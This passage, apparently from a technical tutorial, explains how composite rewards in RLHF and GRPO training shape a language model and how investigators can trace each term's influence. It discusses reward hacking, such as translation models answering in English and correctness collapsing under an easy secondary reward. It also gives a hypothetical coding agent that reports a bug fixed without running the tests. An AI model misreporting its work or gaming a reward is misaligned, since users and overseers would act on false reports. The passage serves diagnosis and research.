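| (0.6, 0.4) | −6 | +4 | −2 | 12% |

The log-odds rise by 8, half from the new model and half from the primary model's lower weight. The increase in probability cannot be split this way, because either change alone leaves the agreeable answer at 0.25 per cent, while the two together bring it to 12 per cent. A team that retrained with weights (0.6, 0) would see the agreeable answers almost disappear and might blame only the user-feedback model, although keeping that model and restoring the primary model's weight to 1 would have worked just as well.

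The KL penalty makes the ideal policy change smoothly with the weights instead of switching abruptly at equal weights. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the agreeable answer is 12 per cent at weights (0.6, 0.4), 50 per cent at equal weights and 88 per cent at (0.4, 0.6). A smaller $\beta$ makes the change steeper. Only the ratios $w_i/\beta$ matter, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

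Real training may not reach this optimum. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, define the induced reward of any policy as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the reward for which that policy would be optimal. An investigator with access to probabilities from both the starting model and the trained one can compute the induced reward for two responses and compare the difference with the corresponding difference in the weighted sum. If the two differences are far apart, the preference models and their weights do not fully explain the tendency.

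### What pairwise comparisons do not determine

The weights in the example were easy to interpret because both models used the same scale, on which the two answers differ by exactly 1. Separately trained preference models offer no such guarantee. Most learn from pairwise choices through a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

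The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any number $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. More data will not determine this offset, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the model did better on the first prompt.

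The scale of the scores depends on how noisy the labels are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a more general model, in which the probability is $\sigma(\mu/s)$, where $\mu$ is the difference in quality and $s$ is the amount of noise. A model trained on the choices learns only the ratio $\mu/s$, so a small difference with little noise can produce the same score gap as a large difference with a lot of noise. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two responses 95 per cent of the time, and hurried raters, judging an equally large difference in quality, pick it 73 per cent of the time. The fitted scores will differ by about 2.9 in the careful raters' model and about 1.0 in the hurried raters' model. At equal nominal weights, the careful raters' model then has almost three times as much influence on the policy.

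In the business-plan example, suppose the developers clean up the user feedback and the gap between the two scores doubles from 1 to 2. This makes the policy far more agreeable, even though the weights stay at (0.6, 0.4). The log-odds of the agreeable answer rise from −2 to +2, and its probability rises from 12 to 88 per cent.

In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of weighted sums in general. Their method computes a separate improved policy for each objective, limits how far each one can move from the current policy, and then trains the actual policy to imitate a weighted mixture of them. The weights then control each objective's influence regardless of the units it is measured in.

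The offset is harmless under a weighted sum because it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. It cancels in the log-odds, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. It can still mislead a team that compares average scores across different sets of prompts.

Rules that compare one model's score with another's, or with a fixed number, depend on the offset. Suppose the reward is the smaller of two models' scores. Response A scores 1 and 1, and response B scores 0 and 3, so A gets the higher reward, 1 to 0. Adding 5 to all of the first model's scores for this prompt does not change either model's prediction for any pair of responses. But A now scores 6 and 1, and B scores 5 and 3, so B gets the higher reward, 3 to 1. A gate that compares a safety score with a fixed threshold, such as the one in Llama 2, has the same weakness.

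### Weighted sum, minimum and log-sigmoid sum

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues remove the offset by scoring each response against a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model, trained a predictor on the scores, and used its estimate of a chosen percentile. If $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's score, then $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on quality $i$. They use the sum of the logarithms as the reward:

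$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If judgements on different qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats its reference on every quality, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. The assumption would fail if, say, a single factual error made raters mark a response down for both helpfulness and safety.

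The table compares the three rules on responses with different chances of beating the reference. The first two come from the paper. The sum and the minimum use scores relative to the reference, so the offset has no effect.

| Chance of beating the reference on each quality | Equal-weight sum of scores | Minimum score | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 2.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.20 | −0.81 |
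| 0.90 and 0.99 | 6.79 | 2.20 | −0.12 |

The plain sum ties the balanced response with the one that usually loses on one quality, because an extreme score on the other quality makes up for it. Both other rules favour the balanced response. In the last row, raising the better score from 0.90 to 0.99 leaves the minimum unchanged, increases the log-sigmoid sum slightly and increases the plain sum a great deal. With $\beta = 1$, the plain sum makes the response in the last row 11 times as likely, relative to the balanced one, as it was in the starting model. The log-sigmoid sum makes it only 1.1 times as likely. A preference model's scores seldom separate a very good response from a slightly better one reliably, so the plain sum rewards score increases most where the scores are least reliable.

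Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with small preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. A response counted as a win if a larger evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum they found, and the gap was widest when the policy had moved far from the starting model, where the weighted sum's results got worse. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models in the reward, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without the reference did worse than the raw score, as expected if the offsets matter, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

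The choice of references sets the balance between the parts of the reward, as weights otherwise would. If the helpfulness reference is easy to beat, the helpfulness part of the reward soon levels off and training concentrates on harmlessness. An investigator looking for a bad weighting in such a system should check the references.

With the log-sigmoid sum, the log-odds can also be split into one part for each preference model, because the reward is still a sum over the models. A minimum doesn't allow this split, because each response's score comes only from the model that scores it lowest, which may be a different model for the flattering answer than for the plain one. Tracing a tendency under a minimum therefore requires recording which model set the reward for each response.

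### One preference model trained on many people

A preference model can represent a group of people instead of a quality such as helpfulness. A single model trained on many people's choices combines their preferences before any weighting takes place. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the preference model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

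"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when the preference model can't see some of the information that affects raters' choices, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20 per cent of users gain 10 units of benefit from reading about the grant and 80 per cent lose 1 unit. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the preference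 model gives a lower score to responses that mention it.

The comparisons would look the same if the low-income students gained 1 unit instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. A single person's choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because people choose more consistently when the difference is large. Shirali and colleagues prove that this consistency does not help when the choices come from an anonymous mixture of at least two types of people.

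Merging can also favour responses that nobody likes much. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. An investigator who found the trained model writing medium-length summaries might look for a fault in the length rule when the cause is the merging of raters' preferences.

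The ranking also depends on which responses the raters saw. In another example, with two equally common types of rater and three responses, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. This happens even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that the Borda ranking could change with the sampling in 20 per cent of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that language models are especially prone to this because a set of sampled responses may contain many near-copies of one answer.

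Combining ratings made under different instructions has the same effect as combining ratings from people with different preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The rate was 52.4 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7 per cent for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the one trained on both. In a composite reward, the combined model would be a single term with a single weight, and adjusting the weights would not change how the model trades helpfulness against harmlessness.

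One remedy is to have the preference model predict a range of scores for each response. The range is wide when raters disagreed about similar responses. In one version of the method, the response explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the training data covered helpfulness alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone and 53 per cent for both. A low figure suggests that a preference model has merged different standards. Another version, which judged each response by the bottom of its range, cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4 per cent.

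### Pareto optimality for the models and for the people

Pareto optimality is always relative to a list of scores, and in a composite reward those scores come from preference models, not from people. Suppose Ana gets a benefit of 10 from response A, 0 from B, 4 from C and 3 from D, while Ben gets 0, 10, 4 and 3. Both always choose the response that benefits them more, and a preference model learns from their pooled choices. C beats A half the time, B half the time and D every time. A and B each beat every other response half the time. C therefore has the highest Borda count, and a policy that always answers C is Pareto optimal with respect to the preference model's score.

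For Ana and Ben it is not, because a coin flip between A and B would give each of them 5 on average instead of 4. The preference model cannot detect this improvement because the choices do not record how much better A is than C for Ana. Adding a second preference model that gives all four responses the same score would not help. Errors that all the preference models share, such as extra points for flattery that no user wants, can have the same effect.

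### How much average benefit can pooled preferences lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$, so choices follow utilities more closely when $\kappa$ is larger. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. With a distortion of 2, users may get only half of the achievable average utility.

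Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies a single comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\kappa = 5$. Ordinary RLHF without a KL limit does worse, but its distortion is never more than the square of this number, or about 6.4. With a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$.

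The proof of the exponential result describes a fault that could occur in practice. Nearly all the comparisons involve a response $c$ that the majority love but the starting model almost never writes. Instead, it writes $a$, which is worth a little to the majority, or $b$, which is worth a lot to a tiny minority and nothing to everyone else. The preference model fits the comparisons with $c$ well but the rare comparisons between $a$ and $b$ badly, and it scores $b$ above $a$. The KL limit keeps the policy from writing $c$ much more often, so training moves almost all the probability to $b$. The fault depends on a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the policy can produce. Whether RLHF can perform this badly when the two match is an open question.

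Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL limit. Because it doesn't reduce the comparisons to one score per response, the log-odds can't be split in the way that makes a weighted sum easy to trace.

These are worst cases over all possible populations, and they concern the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups, and seeks a guarantee that covers several overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could require solving up to $2^K$ learning problems, with little data for each.

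### Averaging people's rewards or protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) present what they call an impossibility result for a single preference model. They prove a lower bound on how much worse the resulting policy is for a given group than a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. When two groups want opposite things, no single policy can serve both as well as separate policies would, so the result is not by itself a reason to prefer another way of combining their preferences.

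Their experiments are better evidence against pooling. They simulated two groups of users with GPT-4 and trained one preference model on both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 per cent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 per cent. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the first and 42.0 per cent for the second. The model was then less accurate than chance for the smaller group, so a policy trained to maximise its scores would tend to move away from what that group wanted.

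The remedy first groups the raters by assigning each one to the preference model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its own raters, and repeating both steps. Each reinforcement learning step then trains the policy on the group whose score is currently lowest. In a test with two simulated groups, the resulting policy beat its starting model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons for the first group and 60.0 per cent for the second. A policy trained on a single preference model with evenly mixed data won 56.0 and 52.0 per cent. GPT-4 was also the judge, and the test had only 50 prompts, so the gap for the first group could easily be noise.

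Shirali and colleagues defend the average. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining the groups' rewards for a response must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, if it is to give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Max-min fails this test because it depends on which group is worst off, and adding a constant to one group's scores can change that without changing any prediction about the group's choices. Measuring each group's score against a reference response avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose the reference, and that choice determines what counts as being equally well off. They argue that, among weighted sums, weighting every person equally is the natural choice because anything else needs a strong justification.

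Max-min can also impose large losses on some groups for a small gain to the worst-off group. If one policy gives three equally large groups rewards of 5, 5 and 1, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1.1, max-min selects the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Averaging groups' scores gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, even if they care no more than anyone else, because their Bradley-Terry scores are larger. A developer also cannot learn the average from anonymous choices, but Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. With more information about the raters, a developer can train one preference model for each type of person and average the scores.

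In the Pell Grant example, averaging the benefits would have got the right answer, as would max-min, which protects the worst-off group, because the average benefit was positive. The mistake came from training that counted choices instead of benefits. Averaging and max-min disagree only when the majority's total gain exceeds the minority's loss. The average is hard to fault when the minority only gets a summary of the wrong length, but a developer might reasonably accept a lower average to keep a student from losing advice they need to afford college. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Developers can do that openly with a weighted sum if they have kept a separate preference model for each group.

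## Measuring how much each reward term drives training

The weights in a training configuration show how much the developers intended each reward term to count, but a term's actual influence also depends on how often the policy can earn it and how much its scores vary. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Pacman with a reward of 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for a ghost and −10 for dying. With no extra weights on the terms, the agent concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze holds so many of them, although someone who read only the reward function might have expected it to hunt ghosts.

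### What to log

The training code should store every term's score for every response, along with the prompt and the training step. An investigator can then compute each term's mean, spread, how often it has saturated, and its correlation with the other terms.

Because GRPO subtracts each group's mean, only the spread within a group matters. If a safety model gives 0.9 to every response to harmless prompts and 0.2 to every response to risky ones, its scores vary widely over the batch but have no effect on the advantages.

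A term has saturated in a group when every response gets the same score on it, and the mean score then shows whether they all passed or all failed. If the total reward is the same for the whole group, GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives a side effect of normalising the advantages again over the whole batch. When there is a single reward and it still varies in $M$ of the batch's $B$ groups, the advantages in those groups grow by a factor of $\sqrt{B/M}$, so they double if only a quarter of the groups still vary.

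These figures change during training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. By step 400 the length reward was almost constant, so a team that examined only that stage could conclude that length had never mattered. Averages can also hide a change. Under GRPO, the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps, although the average length score stayed almost perfect.

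### Effective weight

When the composite reward is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, we can define the effective weight of term $i$ within a group as

$$e_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i r_i,\, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The covariance measures how far the weighted term and the total rise and fall together. Effective weights add up to one because covariances add:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(w_i r_i, R) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i,\, R\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

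The effective weights come from writing the variance of the total reward as a sum of covariances. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust GRPO for correlated rewards, shows that this identity holds exactly in every finite group. The weights are therefore exact for the responses in the group, even if there are only four.

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to one prompt. Two are correct and eight are brief, including one that is both. Correctness and brevity each earn one point and have equal nominal weights.

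| Kind of response | Number | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1 | 2 | +2.29 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | +0.63 |
| Wrong and brief | 7 | 1 | +0.63 |
| Wrong and long | 7 | 0 | −1.04 |

A score that is 1 for a fraction $p$ of responses and 0 for the rest has variance $p(1-p)$. That gives 0.109 for correctness and 0.25 for brevity. The covariance between them is zero, because one response in 16 is both correct and brief, as expected if the two were independent. The total variance is therefore 0.359, with 30 per cent from correctness and 70 per cent from brevity.

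Brevity has the larger share because it splits the group evenly, while correctness separates two responses from the other fourteen.

Suppose a training update multiplied each response's probability by $\exp(\eta A)$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\eta$ is small, and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. The average of $w_i r_i$ would rise by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i r_i, R)/\mathrm{std}(R)$, so $e_i$ is also term $i$'s share of the gain in total reward. With $\eta = 0.1$, the proportion of brief responses would rise from 50 to about 54 per cent, and the proportion of correct ones from 12.5 to about 14 per cent. A real update changes a network's parameters, so it can also change the probabilities of responses outside the group.

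When the terms are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight. For correctness to account for 70 per cent of the variance in this group, the developers would have to raise its weight from 1 to about 2.3.

Correlation can make an effective weight negative. Suppose neither of the two correct responses is brief, and correctness has half the weight of brevity. The effective weights are then about −2 per cent for correctness and 102 per cent for brevity. The update above would make correct answers slightly rarer, even though they are rewarded.

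Under GRPO, an investigator can summarise a whole batch by averaging the effective weights over the groups in which the total reward varies. GRPO scales the advantages in each of those groups to a variance of one, so the average gives each term's share of the variance in the signal that the optimiser receives. This calculation excludes a KL penalty in the training loss. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, the penalty counts as one of the reward terms.

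### GRPO neglects terms with low variance

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between each term and the GRPO advantage. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of the weighted term and $\sigma$ for that of the total:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i r_i, R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Multiplying this by $\sigma_i/\sigma$ gives the effective weight. In the 16-response example, the correlations are 0.55 for correctness and 0.83 for brevity. Other things being equal, the advantages correlate more strongly with the term that has the larger variance.

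Their proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each term within the group before adding:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

If the $K$ terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. In the example, a correct long response now gets +1.65 and a wrong short one gets +0.62. Each term accounts for half of the variance.

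Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 actions, each with a hidden average value. Three rewards equalled that value plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second was also reduced by a tenth of the first. GRPO improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

This test also shows a weakness in effective weight. If the policy tries all the actions equally often, about nine-tenths of the variance in the total is noise in the first reward. The first reward therefore has a very high effective weight, but the noise pushes in a different direction each time, so it mainly slows learning and doesn't teach a particular habit. If a scorer is random, as an AI judge can be, an investigator can score each response twice and take the covariance between a term in one scoring and the total in the other. Noise that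 is independent between the two scorings then averages out.

The translation experiments are closer to practice. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, in some cases by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini, judging the translations, preferred them to the starting model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. MO-GRPO kept readability at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66, and won 68.8 per cent of comparisons. They plotted the spread of scores for another base model, and readability varied more than accuracy throughout training.

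In translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 per cent. Ichihara and colleagues then changed the readability term so that it heavily penalised text in other languages. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs dropped to 1.2 per cent, and its win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. So the readability term was itself faulty, and its high variance amplified the fault. An investigator can use a large effective weight to decide which term to examine first, but the term itself may need fixing rather than its weight.

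Balancing the terms can also leave the model with little to learn. When a preference model favoured long answers and a length term opposed them, MO-GRPO barely changed Llama's scores. The preference score went from 5.26 to 5.28, and the length score ended at 0.42. GRPO raised the preference score to 5.56, but the length score fell to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting model the right outcome when two important terms conflict, though developers who cared more about the preference score would disagree.

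They acknowledge that equal influence may be wrong for terms such as safety and style. Standardising also magnifies trivial differences, because scores that run from 0.500 to 0.501 within a group can count as much as scores that run from 0 to 1. A variant that scaled each term by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand, also avoided the translation failure, so sensible scales may matter more than standardising within each group.

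An investigator who finds per-term standardisation in the code should check where the weights enter. A weight that multiplies a score before standardisation cancels out. In GDPO, Liu and colleagues standardise each term as MO-GRPO does, but they apply the weights after that step and then normalise the weighted sum over the batch.

### How standardisation cancels a small weight

Developers often give a secondary reward term a small weight so that it cannot interfere with correctness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) points out that GRPO can remove this protection. If the secondary term rewards brevity and no response in a group is correct, each response's total reward is either zero or the brevity weight. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that weight. When $K$ of $G$ responses are brief, each brief one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-K)/K}$.

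The table compares the group of 16 above with another group in which eight responses are brief and none is correct. Correctness has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Weight on brevity | Brevity's effective weight, two correct | Advantage of a wrong brief response, two correct | Brevity's effective weight, none correct | Advantage of a brief response, none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +0.63 | 100% | +1 |
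| 0.5 | 36% | +0.30 | 100% | +1 |
| 0.1 | 2% | −0.22 | 100% | +1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | −0.36 | 100% | +1 |

A weight of 0.1 works as intended when the group contains two correct responses, making brief but wrong responses less likely, but when the group contains none, training rewards brevity at full strength. On prompts so hard that each response has a 2 per cent chance of being correct, about 72 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct response. In most of those groups, brevity supplies the entire training signal, so its average effective weight is far above its nominal 0.1.

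Li and colleagues calculated where training would end in a simplified model with groups of eight responses. In each response, the policy tries to answer correctly, takes an easy route to the secondary reward, or earns nothing, and no response earns both rewards. When 90 per cent of attempts at a correct answer succeeded, the policy settled on attempting the answer for any secondary weight below the correctness weight. At a 50 per cent success rate, the secondary weight had to stay below about 0.52 times the correctness weight from one starting policy and 0.29 times from another. At 30 per cent, the limit was 0.21 times for a policy that began by mostly attempting the answer, but even 0.001 times was too high for one that began by mostly taking the easy route. In their experiments on language models, smaller weights likewise delayed the collapse of correctness but did not reliably prevent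 it.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but skips dividing by its standard deviation, preserves the weight. In the same model, the secondary weight then only has to be below the success rate times the correctness weight. But skipping the division also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a small model to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs the format score never improved, and none of the final model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76 per cent under ordinary GRPO.

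Changing a weight can also have little effect even when standardising does not cancel it. In mathematics training on a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length term from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of answers over the length limit on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. It clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Cancellation cannot explain the GDPO result, because GDPO applies the weights after standardising. Liu and colleagues attribute the small changes to the length target being much easier than correctness, so that the model meets it at almost any weight.

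### Splitting expected future reward by term

In tasks with many steps, an action's immediate reward can be a poor guide to why the policy chose it. An agent may accept a fuel cost now because it expects a safe landing later. Reinforcement learning represents this with a Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-function, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

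$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q_i^\pi$ counts only rewards from term $i$. Every component has to describe the same policy, the one the agent actually follows.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong when each component is learned as if the agent would go on to pursue that term alone, as in an earlier method called HRA. In a small grid world, an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still collect gold elsewhere, and its treasure component predicted that it could still collect the treasure, but no single policy would do both. The paper's own method updates every component using the action that maximises the total predicted value. The paper proves that, with a table of values and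 standard learning conditions, all the components converge to their correct values under the optimal policy.

Septon and colleagues used HRA for their Pacman agents, so the agents' component values may have had the same fault. Even so, bar charts of those values helped people identify the agents' priorities.

If the component values are correct, an investigator can explain a choice between two actions by subtracting one action's component values from the other's. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation. Suppose a coding agent chooses to report that a bug is fixed instead of running the tests first. After weighting, reporting scores 0.12 higher on friendliness and 0.06 higher on brevity but 0.14 lower on honesty, so its total is 0.04 higher.

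With a dozen terms such a list becomes hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the set needs brevity as well as friendliness, because friendliness contributes only 0.12 against a total disadvantage of 0.14. A matching set of disadvantages shows why every member of the first set is needed. In this case it contains only honesty, which would outweigh friendliness if brevity were absent.

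Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Its reward includes terms for staying upright, approaching the pad and slowing down. These are shaping terms, which developers add to guide learning. The shaping terms for speed and distance decided almost every choice, even near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. The HRA agent also predicted large positive values for some terms that could only subtract reward, an error that a single combined value would have hidden. The researchers traced it to small errors that the optimiser made early in training and that later updates amplified.

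People with no training in AI can use these breakdowns, although few find subtle faults. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Those who saw a bar for each reward term described the agent's decision-making more accurately. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies. The cause was again a mismatch between policies, as the agent had learned these predictions while exploring with random actions, which sometimes hit allies.

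### Large value, little influence

A term's value shows how much reward the agent expects from it, which is different from how much the term affects what the agent does. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a term's ideal influence in a state as the distance between the action of the optimal policy and the action of the policy that would be optimal without that term. Computing this would mean training again for every term. For actions that are continuous quantities, such as engine thrust, they use one small step of policy improvement instead:

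$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \nabla_a Q^\pi_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\|$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how the value changes with the action, $Q^\pi_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum without term $i$, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $a$ is the policy's current preferred action. Dividing $I_i$ by the total over all terms gives term $i$'s fractional influence.

The two Q-functions differ by $w_i Q_i^\pi$, so the influence equals $\lambda\|\nabla_a\, w_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)\|$, which is proportional to how steeply that component changes with the action. Suppose a lander has an expected bonus of 100 at any thrust $a$ between 0 and 1, and a fuel penalty of $2a$. At $a = 0.5$ the bonus has a value of 100 and the fuel term a value of −1, but only the fuel term has any influence, because the bonus doesn't change with thrust. Similarly, a preference model that gives every response in a group 0.9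 has an effective weight of zero, because its score doesn't vary within the group.

The simplified formula can mislead once a policy has settled. At an action where the total value peaks, the gradients of the components sum to zero. If only two terms vary with the action, their gradients are equal and opposite, so each has a fractional influence of one half, whatever its weight.

MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each reward term's influence during training. In Lunar Lander, the landing bonus had little influence early on, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then declined. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had found.

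Comparing predicted with actual rewards revealed a problem outside the reward function. Near the end of an episode, the predicted landing bonus stayed flat although the agent was about to receive it. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before it gave the bonus, and the agent's observations did not change during that time, so the agent could not tell how soon the bonus would come. Adding the time since the lander stopped moving to the observations made the predictions much more accurate.

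In a version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles, a two-legged robot is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling. Early in training, agents often stood still. The falling penalty dominated their decisions, and the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. A random policy falls far more often than it walks, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, the agents made significantly more forward progress early on. This experiment is stronger evidence than the influence figures alone because it changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

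All these measures describe the current policy. An investigator can put new weights into the formula for $Q^\pi$ to see how the current policy would score under them, or which action it would first shift towards. A policy retrained with those weights would reach different states and face different choices, so it could behave quite differently. The components are also a network's predictions about the agent's future, and these can be wrong.

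### What a critic with one output per term could offer

GRPO learns no Q-function, so the influence metric does not apply to it. Effective weight is available instead, but only for whole responses.

Some other training methods use a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. Tan and colleagues trained language models with a critic that has one output for each preference, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. For each token, they computed each preference's advantage from the change in its output. They used these advantages to decide when training may temporarily sacrifice one preference for the others, but an investigator could use them for diagnosis. If an assistant writes that a bug is fixed without having checked, the friendliness output might rise at the word "fixed" while the honesty output falls.

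Such a critic can also compare words that the model did not write. When a language model adds a token, the next state is the longer text, so the value of a candidate token is the critic's prediction after appending it. An investigator could append "fixed" and then "untested" to the same unfinished sentence and get a reward difference explanation for the two words. This method fails when the next state depends on something outside the model, such as the output of a program it runs. Influence also needs another definition here, because words don't vary continuously. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the action probabilities with and without the reward term.

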